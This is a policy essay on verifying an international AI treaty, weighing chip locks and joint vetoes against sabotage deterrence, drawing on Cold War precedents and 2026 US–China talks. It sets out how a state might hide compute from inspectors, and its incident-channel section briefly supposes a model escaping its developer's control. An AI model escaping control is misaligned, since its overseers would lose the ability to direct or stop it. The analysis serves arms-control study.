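A mutual veto enforced by a two-signature lock restricts only chips built or modified to obey the lock, and deterrence by sabotage covers only sites that State B has found. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) is mainly about cheating on treaties, but it notes that deterrence also depends on locating a rival's compute. How serious a hidden site is depends on what State A could do with it.

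### A hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose A keeps 10,000 H100s without locks in an undeclared building. At 40 per cent of full speed, each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. With 100,000 chips, A would need 29 days.

This is a modest run by 2026 standards, a fifth the size of Grok 4's and about a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's. The same 10,000 chips would need nearly eight years to match GPT-6 Astra, so A could not reach the frontier just by running them longer. Better algorithms would help, since the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year at the rate Scher and colleagues cite. If A waited a year, it could train a model as capable as the 289-day run's in 96 days, and after two years in 32. Alternatively, after two years it could train that model in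 289 days with only about 1,100 chips.

Declared projects would benefit from the same algorithms, so A would not gain on B this way. The hidden site is more dangerous if a fixed level of ability is enough to start an intelligence recursion, because even a small site would eventually reach that level.

A's site would draw roughly 10 to 15 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s. Teague and colleagues include servers and network switches and allow 150 megawatts for 100,000 chips, or 15 per 10,000. Colossus 2 has about a hundred times as much power as A's site, and even the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has eight times its computing capacity. The table compares sites of different sizes by how long the run would take and what cooling equipment might be visible in satellite images.

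| H100-equivalents | Power | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Visible cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | 29 days | Very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 10–15 MW | 289 days | Cooling towers or water chillers too big for the building |
| 1,000 | 1–1.5 MW | 8 years | Chillers like a hospital's |
| 100 | 0.1–0.15 MW | 79 years | Ordinary air conditioning |

After three years of threefold improvements each year, the site with 1,000 chips could produce the same ability in 107 days. A could then do this in a building with about as much cooling as a hospital, instead of the conspicuous building it would need today.

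### Looking for the building

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts if nobody is hiding them. A site with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. An automated classifier they cite found every datacentre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that this is thin evidence for a precise limit, and A's site is close to 10 megawatts.

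Electricity records are another clue, because a datacentre draws nearly the same power day and night. Cryptocurrency mines do too, and American officials have identified 137 in the United States. Ansari describes software that distinguishes AI training from other computing with 95 per cent accuracy when the datacentre's operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work, and no published study gives a false-alarm rate for power monitoring. B would also need records from A's utilities, and A could avoid the grid by generating its own power.

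The search for undeclared computing power is manageable for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 datacentres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount but still few enough for inspectors to visit. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 for sites above 0.1 megawatts, and a site that small could also pass for one of millions of ordinary business customers.

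All this assumes that the owner does not try to conceal the site. If A does try, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the larger size difficult to conceal. They give no probability that B would find one, and it is hard to judge from public information what intelligence agencies could achieve by combining their methods.

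Teague and colleagues consider whether A could hide a computing site on the seabed. Seawater would cool the site for free, and in open coastal water its heat would usually be indistinguishable from natural variations in temperature. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but B would need a listening device within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres, probably inside A's territorial waters, and ships and wind farms make the same sound. Building the site would be much harder to hide, because B can track the ships that lay submarine cables. There are about 60 in the world, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site needs. The researchers think A would do better to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where lorries and staff attract little notice.

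They also consider maintenance the main obstacle to training underwater, and it matters on land too. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, A's run would stop about 1,370 times, or once every five hours. A therefore needs technicians on site throughout, and any of them might talk. If 300 people know what the building is for, and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it during the run, the chance that at least one does is 78 per cent. If an offer of asylum and money doubled each person's chance to 1 per cent, the total would rise to 95 per cent. Real employees' choices would not be independent, since A would pick loyal people and watch them, but the calculation shows why so many proposals include protection for whistleblowers.

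One country's secret sites may also be easier to find than the other's. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI maps American sites by combining satellite images with building permits and other local documents. Foreigners are unlikely to have access to such useful records in China, so a secret American site would probably be easier to find than a Chinese one.

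### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips and their supply chain rather than relying on finding secret buildings. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, count it there and install cameras to check that it stays. If they did this for every new chip, they would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began.

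Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a private key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The test fails if A extracts the key, because another machine near the server could then reply in the chip's place.

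*Verifying International Agreements on AI* arranges its checks in six layers, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the others. The layers include security features inside the chips, separate devices such as network taps and power sensors, and arrangements that rely on people, including whistleblowers. Much of this scheme concerns declared sites, which is sensible because A may not need a secret building. If A could secretly divert 1 per cent of the capacity of its million declared chips, it would have the equivalent of the 10,000-chip site. Inspectors can guard against this with "compute accounting", in which the owner shows that its declared jobs account for nearly all the hours its chips were available.

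Older chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites like A's if one state somehow held them all. Knowing who owns a chip is also less useful than knowing which building it is in. Epoch AI's public catalogue of large datacentres covers only about 15 per cent of the chips, though it was never meant to be complete.

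Smuggling makes sales records unreliable. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Many of these chips may now be doing ordinary commercial work, and Chinese officials may know where they are. But China's government never had to declare them, so an American negotiator would have to take its count partly on trust.

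Locks on new chips will be slow to deal with this stock. IFP, an American think tank, finds that developers have kept using earlier generations of AI chips for frontier training for roughly four years. If factories began fitting locks to every chip in 2031, those sold without locks in 2030 would therefore remain competitive until about 2034, and a government willing to pay for more electricity could use them for longer. Aarne and Petrie propose registering the unlocked chips and keeping them out of unregistered datacentres. They accept that small amounts of compute would escape the system, but think it could still govern the most powerful models.

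### How much a small hidden share matters

The most optimistic figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published a plan in July 2026 for a joint US–China system of monitored datacentres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who helped with the plan, reports the group's estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a state secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

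A reader's comment on the group's list of further research, *Plan A*, quotes a more detailed estimate from one of the plan's supplements. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal and did it well, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, but one reply says this figure does not allow for later detection.

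A small percentage of a very large stock can still be a lot of computing power. At 40 per cent of full speed, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could complete State A's planned run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 96 days, if A could connect them well enough. The hidden project might therefore be able to train a large model, so the group's confidence has to rest on how slowly the project would improve afterwards, because AI researchers need compute for their experiments too.

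The group's best guess is that a project with a tenth of the compute would take six times as long to go through an intelligence recursion, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. If a recursion took a year at full scale, it would take six years with a tenth of the compute. With a hundredth, it would take 36 years if the same ratio held again, or 12 to 64 years using the ends of the group's range. The group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. The estimate also depends on how much the hidden project can learn from the declared ones, since it could copy new algorithms without extra chips.

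The plan is to build more declared chips while restricting new algorithms, so that hidden chips become a shrinking share of the total. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls the extra chips "dry tinder", because a state could quickly turn them to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. Under a mutual veto, then, a larger declared stock makes a secret site less important but an open breakout more dangerous.

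### Training in hundreds of places

A could also avoid having a large hidden site by using distributed training, in which many small groups of chips each work on a different part of the data and exchange results over a network. If A divided its 10,000 H100s into 625 groups of 16, each group would draw perhaps 20 kilowatts, and nothing outside the buildings would reveal what was inside.

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues requires states to declare clusters above 16 H100s, in the hope that ordinary internet connections would be too slow to join smaller ones together. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) tests this assumption with a simulator built on published experiments and concludes that the original rule left a loophole. Because the rule measured clusters only by computing speed, an evader could fit a large model on small undeclared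 sites by using chips with a lot of memory for their speed. A revised rule also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. According to MIRI, this nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and forces the evader to use five times as many sites.

MIRI considers such an operation very unlikely to stay secret, because technicians would have to visit each of its tens of thousands of sites. That seems right for a frontier run, but it is less reassuring about smaller runs as algorithms improve. The simulator also extrapolates to sizes that nobody has tried. MIRI also relies on challenge inspections, which the United States and China must both vote for under the draft treaty.

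Methods for spreading training over several sites may improve for reasons unrelated to cheating. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past growth continues, the leading system in June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, more than any existing industrial site uses. It suggests that companies may spread training over several sites to get enough power, in which case their engineers would be solving problems that a cheat also has to solve.

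At declared sites, inspectors can use what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes as limits on the data that can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The connection would be fast enough to carry a finished model's answers but too slow for training with other groups. B could use these limits to stop A's registered datacentres from joining a hidden run, but they would have no effect on chips that inspectors had never seen.

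Sabotage also works poorly against dispersed sites. Suppose that halfway through the run B found and destroyed 100 of the 625 sites. The other 525 could finish the second half in 172 days instead of 145, a delay of less than a month. An attack on the software that coordinates the sites might delay the run longer, but B would first have to find a way into it.

### Chips abroad, longer thinking and copied models

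Chips in one country may be used by customers in another. Chinese customers also use computing power in datacentres outside China. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves this out, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts more than the chips inside the country.

Ownership can also be unclear. FDD (2026), a hawkish American think tank, reported in June that chip orders had surged in Southeast Asia, where many Chinese companies have subsidiaries, but it could not say how many chips had reached Chinese firms this way. American guidance allowed companies that had already bought controlled equipment without a licence to keep using it until further notice.

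A mutual veto could handle rented chips fairly well if they had locks, because a lock would require the same two signatures in Malaysia as in Shanghai. Without locks, an agreement that counted only the chips on each country's territory would miss them. Threatened sabotage is harder to carry out against rented compute in a neutral country, because the rival would have to attack a third state's property and disrupt the datacentre's other users. The rival might have an easier option if its own companies owned the datacentre or supplied its equipment, since it could tell them to end the contract. Renting is therefore a good way for China to obtain chips, though not for a project that the US is determined to stop.

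A hidden site can also be useful without training anything. It can run a finished model for longer or in many copies, which can work separately with only slow connections between them. A's 625 small sites could therefore run a frontier model well, though training one on them would be awkward. If A smuggled out the weights of a model it had trained with B's approval, it could run that model on the hidden chips to do research B had never approved.

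Distillation also saves compute. A developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives it some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating the original work. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of procurement documents and finds that the Chinese military is buying models trained on American compute or distilled from American models. Distillation is better for catching up than for taking the lead, because it requires a stronger model to copy. But it means that neither a FLOP threshold nor a count of destroyed chips accurately measures what a hidden project can achieve. The AI Futures Project lists better limits on the gains from distillation among the problems it has yet to solve.

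### What each method encourages states to hide

Under a mutual veto, an unregistered datacentre is a violation whatever its chips are doing, so the owner of an ordinary datacentre has a good reason to register it. Once the harmless sites are registered, the few large ones that are missing stand out. If one party has left a large site off the register, the other can demand an explanation without first finding out whether the site is being used to design a superintelligence or forecast the weather. The party that cheats also has something to lose, since the other can stop approving its declared training runs.

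The simplest form of MAIM gives the owner the opposite incentive. No rule requires A to declare anything, and B can attack the sites it can see. A might hide or bury even ordinary datacentres in case B mistook them for something worse. Each hidden datacentre would give B another suspicious building to investigate, and B would learn less from finding a hidden site, since it might be an ordinary one. Barnett and Scher worry that a standoff of threats is stable only while rivals can see into each other's projects, and the threat itself gives them a reason to hide those projects. Iran kept inspectors away from its damaged sites after the bombing for much the same reason.

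Supporters of MAIM want states to agree on openness and limits on hardening, which would reduce this incentive. If both states kept to those limits, the methods would differ less. But A would have to trust B to use what it learned only against dangerous projects, while B kept its weapons ready.

Under the veto, a state that suspects its rival of keeping a secret reserve of chips may be tempted to keep one too, as insurance. If each hid 1 per cent of its chips, neither would gain much, but each would eventually find signs of the other's reserve and have trouble telling insurance from a breakout. To allow for this, the agreement could start with a period in which states could declare forgotten or hidden chips without penalty.

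Sabotage has one clear advantage: it requires neither a lock on the chips nor permission to enter the site. If B's spies find 10,000 undeclared chips that A keeps in a disused mine, B can try to cut their power or corrupt the training run that night. B could not stop those chips by withholding its signature, because they have no lock.

### After B finds a secret site

Research on detection mostly does not cover how to respond to a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly leave this out of their analysis, and Aarne and Petrie assume that "various forms of retaliation" will deter any cheating that others can detect. A veto without a threat of force would have to rely on milder retaliation.

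Some of the possible responses are substantial. B could publish its evidence, demand an inspection and refuse to sign for any more of A's declared runs. If that left a million declared chips idle, A would lose a hundred times as much research compute as its secret site provides. B's allies could also stop selling A chips and spare parts, which would gradually hurt the secret site because it breaks down every five hours. A government would probably give up the hidden chips if it had kept them as insurance, or if its officials had hidden them without its knowledge.

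These measures would be much weaker if A believed that the secret run was about to start a recursion. If B found the site on day 200, A would need to hold out for only 89 more days, and sanctions usually take longer than that to change a government's mind. A might accept an idle industry in exchange for superintelligence. B could abandon the agreement and start training too, provided its own chips did not need A's signature, but it would start 200 days behind and join the race that the veto was meant to prevent.

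B would then have to disable the site or accept the result. B would be in a stronger position to act than under MAIM, because it could show other governments a large cluster that A had promised not to have. It would still need the means to attack the site, and A would still have nuclear weapons.

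## Whether formal keys could grow out of a sabotage standoff

A state that might have to bomb a nuclear-armed rival's datacentre has good reason to want a safer way of stopping a training run. Supporters of MAIM think this could lead two rivals from threats to shared controls. Hendrycks and colleagues list four things that would make a standoff more stable:

| | One state alone | States together |
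|---|---|---|
| Learning about a project | Espionage | Verification |
| Stopping a project | Sabotage | Joint off-switches |

Joint off-switches have been described as "multilateral maiming". They would stop AI training by agreement rather than by force, as sabotage does, which makes them the most developed form of MAIM.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. States that want the benefits of better AI would have a reason to open their projects to one another, because openness lowers the risk of attack. If growth and better relations followed, the states might eventually allow a slow intelligence recursion under joint supervision, with little tolerance for risk and an agreed division of the benefits. Joint supervision would require something close to a mutual veto, because supervisors who could not withhold permission for the next stage would have no control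 over it.

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They doubt that governments would rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and think that maintaining a deterrence regime could provide one. Neither work proposes requiring a rival's signature before a training run starts, so formal keys would extend their argument.

### Trading one veto for another

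Each state in a standoff already has a partial veto. State B can try to stop State A's run by sabotage, but the attempt may fail or start a war. A key would let B stop the run more reliably and with less effort and risk, and A would get the same power over B's runs. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the general logic. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to a fight.

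B's gain from such a trade is obvious, but A's depends on how often B would sign. In the earlier model of racing, a run is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pC* to A, where *V* is the prize, *p* is B's chance of stopping the run and *C* is what an attack costs A. With keys it is worth *sV*, where *s* is the chance that B signs. A is better off with keys if:

*s* > (1 − *p*) − *pC*/*V*

If *V* is 10 and *C* is 4, the results are:

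| B's chance of stopping the run by sabotage | A prefers keys if B would sign more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 86% of runs |
| 30% | 58% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 70% | 2% |

These invented numbers leave out the value to A of its own veto over B, which would make keys more attractive to A. They still show that a leader who doubts the sabotage threat would insist that B sign in almost every case, and a veto B could almost never use would give it little protection. The two sides could agree on keys much more easily if sabotage were a strong threat.

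B would also have to convince A that the threat is strong. Fearon points out that states know more about their own strength than their rivals do, and have reasons to exaggerate it. If B really has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the run, A may suspect a bluff and put the chance at 10 per cent. B would then think it generous to promise to sign half of A's runs, while A would insist on 86 per cent. B could settle the argument by showing A the software it had planted in A's networks, but A would then remove it.

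### Limits that need no agreement

Rivals can settle on some limits without negotiating. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shaped Cold War thinking about deterrence, called this tacit bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York whom they could not contact beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling thought enemies could coordinate similarly on limits that stand out to both. The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other, and he considered "no gas" much easier to settle on than "some gas", which would have left open how much, where and in what circumstances.

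"No fully automated AI research" is a simple limit of this kind, unlike "no more than 60 per cent automation". But for a tacit limit to work, each side also has to be able to see whether the other is keeping to it. Soldiers can tell when gas is used against them, but B can't easily tell whether humans or AI systems are doing the research in A's laboratory. Rivals could more plausibly settle by example on "no missile strikes on datacentres" or "no datacentres inside mountains".

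Schelling applied the same thinking to weapons in peacetime. A state could hold back on something, make clear why, and keep holding back only while its rival did the same. Such restraint has a mixed record. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a treaty, but in September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a large series of tests it must have prepared in advance. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons through matching announcements, without a treaty or inspections. The withdrawals went better partly because neither leader had much use for those weapons any more. A state that expects superintelligence within a year would be in a position more like the Soviet Union's in 1961.

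Tacit bargaining also can't produce a key, because state A has to let someone load state B's public key into its chips, and both states have to write down which training runs need a signature. Informal restraint could still protect what a later agreement would depend on, such as the factories that would make the locks.

### The missile-defence treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues' main precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain vulnerable to each other's nuclear missiles. A state whose defences could stop a weakened counterattack might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. The treaty allowed each state two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar limits on hardening datacentres,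 and add that even rumours of fortification could alarm a rival.

The superpowers took years to see missile defence this way. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, American defence secretary Robert McNamara argued that defences would speed up the arms race. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin was indignant at the suggestion that a country should not defend its people. Formal talks began in November 1969. By 1972 each side had enough missiles in silos and submarines to retaliate after a surprise attack. Each also knew that existing defences would not stop a large attack, because the Soviet Union had only 64 interceptor launchers around Moscow and the United States had begun putting several warheads on each missile.

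Each state could also check what the other was building. Satellites had photographed missile sites since the early 1960s, and a nationwide defence would have needed enormous radars that took years to build. The treaty barred both states from interfering with each other's satellites or deliberately hiding relevant work from them, and it set up a permanent commission to discuss complaints. It required no inspectors and largely left alone laboratory research, which satellites could not see. The two states signed the Biological Weapons Convention the same spring without comparable means of checking compliance, and it failed badly.

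In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edges of a country, facing outwards. Moscow said this one was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 it admitted that the radar broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it. The United States could spend six years complaining because one radar did not threaten its ability to retaliate. B would have only 145 days before A's training run ended.

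President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002. He argued that the Cold War was over and that the treaty prevented his government from developing defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. Vladimir Putin called this a mistake but did not consider it a threat to Russia, which still had thousands of warheads. Russia then abandoned START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, and in 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as an answer to American defences.

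The treaty lasted 30 years, a good record for an agreement between rivals, and it is encouraging evidence for limits on hardening. It is much weaker evidence for keys, because neither superpower let the other control its missiles, and the missile defenses they gave up did not work well. The United States shut down its only permitted site within months of completing it. Under a mutual veto, A would be giving up projects it expected to succeed.

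The United States left the treaty when it was far stronger than Russia, for reasons that mostly concerned other countries. A leading AI state could leave a mutual veto in the same way, perhaps because a third country had started to race. The withdrawal left Russia about as safe as before, but if A left a mutual veto, B would lose its say over A's training runs.

### How sabotage could prevent the trade

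A threat of sabotage gives states a reason to negotiate, and also to hide and fortify their projects. A leader may prefer to live with the threat, since it might never be carried out and officials can assure themselves that their security is good enough. A veto would be a written concession to a rival, and domestic opponents would object to it.

Fearon's other explanation for failed bargains is that states can't always commit to keeping a promise. If B accepted a key and let its means of sabotage lapse, A could harden its datacentres in the meantime and then leave the agreement. B would therefore want to keep its hackers at work until the locks had proved reliable, and A's engineers would keep finding the hackers' software.

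This would be especially damaging because the locks have to go into chips. Hendrycks and colleagues list tampering with chip factories as a form of covert sabotage states might use. An agent who can spoil chips during manufacture could also put a back door in the lock. A would have to wonder whether B had used the standoff to learn how to defeat the device B was now asking it to trust.

A neutral manufacturer might not reassure either state. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, and they rigged many of the machines so they could read the messages. Chinese officials therefore have good reason to be wary of a Swiss-made lock. Aarne and Petrie's design, which uses one security processor from each bloc, is better because it does not require trust in a third party.

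The trade is still possible. The United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other constantly and still signed the ABM Treaty, but they did not regularly sabotage each other's missiles. Formal keys are more likely to grow out of a standoff in which each state could sabotage the other but seldom does. This is a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja's idea that a state can use limited attacks as messages, because each attack would make states less willing to accept shared hardware.

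### A possible sequence

Two rivals could approach a mutual veto through smaller agreements that would be useful even if they never went further. The early ones have counterparts in the Cold War:

| Step | What it would let B do | Cold War counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Ask about an accident before reacting | Hotline, 1963 |
| Notice of large runs | Compare A's plans with its own intelligence | Notice of some missile tests, 1971 |
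| Inspection | Look inside declared sites | Inspectors at missile bases, under a 1987 treaty |
| Off-switches at a few sites | Halt some runs | None |
| Signed approval | Prevent any large declared run from starting | None |

The superpowers took 24 years to get from the hotline to that inspection treaty, and they never gave each other a switch.

An incident channel needs people on duty at both ends who have the authority to answer, and some agreement about what counts as an incident. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the ship. B could use an AI channel to deny quickly that it had caused a failure in A's datacentre. A would find it harder to report that one of its own models had escaped control, because B might treat the report as grounds for an attack.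 The channel would work better if B had promised not to attack while A was reporting honestly and containing the problem.

To notify each other of large runs, the governments need a threshold that both count in the same way, and laws that make companies report to their own government. But B could use A's notice to decide when and where to strike. India and Pakistan addressed a similar problem in a 1988 agreement, under which they promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities and exchange lists of them every January. They have exchanged lists since 1992, including in years when they fought, although neither can check that the other's list is complete. The United States and China could likewise promise not to sabotage any run that its owner had announced and kept within agreed limits. A could begin by announcing a run at a site that B's satellites already watch, and continue only if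 B replied with a notice of its own.

Inspection has a similar drawback, since what B's experts learn could help an attacker. A might at first admit them only to older sites, or only after a run had ended. Iran's 2015 agreement shows that adversaries can agree to inspections, though the access may not last. But one step doesn't necessarily lead to the next, and the Indian and Pakistani lists have not led to mutual inspections in more than 30 years.

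The first off-switches could cover one declared site in each country, with perhaps 50,000 chips, a twentieth as many as at A's main site. A could still train elsewhere, so this would mainly test the equipment. Fitting locks at two sites should also be much quicker than fitting them across the industry.

The test would need to be long. Suppose the chips at both sites needed a new licence every day and ran for a year without a false stop. After those 730 successful renewals, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.41 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a 145-day run with daily renewals would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one false stop. With five 30-day licences, the chance would be 2 per cent. A would probably insist on the longer licences, and B would then have to wait up to a month for a run to stop.

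Signed approval would extend the locks to every large site, and a run could no longer start while the governments disagreed. It would need agreed grounds for refusal and a fairly complete count of each country's chips. The leading state would have to concede the most at this step, and the pressure to take it may have faded by then. If the growth argument is right, fear of sabotage moves the states toward formal keys, but notices and inspections would reduce that fear, and the states might feel safe enough to stop before signed approval.

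A serious accident could create new pressure for formal keys. The superpowers agreed to the hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. But an accident that killed many people, or that each government blamed on the other, might end cooperation.

### The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

The United States and China are at the very beginning of this sequence. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, they agreed at that meeting to set up a government dialogue, but Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that they signed nothing.

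Chinese and US officials held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander recommend keeping AI safety apart from disputes over chips and tariffs, which is harder to do within trade talks. The leaders also started from different positions. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes Xi urging safeguards at the White House that month while Trump resisted curbs.

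During Xi's state visit, which ended on 25 September, the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text called it an AI dialogue. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title doesn't mean that the talks are specifically about superintelligence. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel if a datacentre failed during a military confrontation.

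The governments have published little about how the incident channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

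The Chinese state-media commentary account 玉渊谭天 reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that negotiators had been short of time in September and planned to take up specific problems in November. It called for a common definition of major risks and serious loss of control, and for rules on which incidents a state must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what the consequences are if it doesn't. Penalties for failing to report would take the channel beyond the Cold War hotline, which each side could use as it pleased.

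Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the November agenda in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the agenda included the alert channel and sharing methods of testing models. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

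It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but five days later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session of the dialogue as due that month. By 5 December neither government appeared to have announced that the session had been held.

The clearest result from Shenzhen is an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it doesn't restrict AI training. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety guardrails, though Bessent described nothing that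 broad the next day.

Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article, calls the incident channel a good first step but points out that it helps only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Such talks could lead towards notice of large training runs, since a government that requires tests before release needs to know which models are coming. But a mutual veto would apply before training even starts.

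The American position in these talks resembles that of the leader who prefers an uncertain threat. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recalls that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent said after Shenzhen that keeping the lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The United States can also slow China's training runs by refusing to sell it chips, and it tightened its export restrictions three days before the leaders met. This gives Washington an imperfect, one-sided veto, which it has little reason to exchange for a mutual one while it believes, as Bessent does, that Chinese chips are probably many years behind.

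No government appears to have endorsed mutual keys or publicly adopted a doctrine of sabotaging rival AI projects. A state could prepare to attack datacentres in secret, so the lack of a public doctrine is only weak evidence that none is doing so. Mutual keys need open consent, so the lack of any endorsement is stronger evidence that governments are not pursuing them.

Proposals to pace frontier development have come mainly from outside the two governments. They include Amodei's appeal, the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, and the AI Futures Project's plan. In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw a possible opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

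Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. There they could make the incident channel more useful by publishing a list of the incidents each side must report and naming the officials who will answer.
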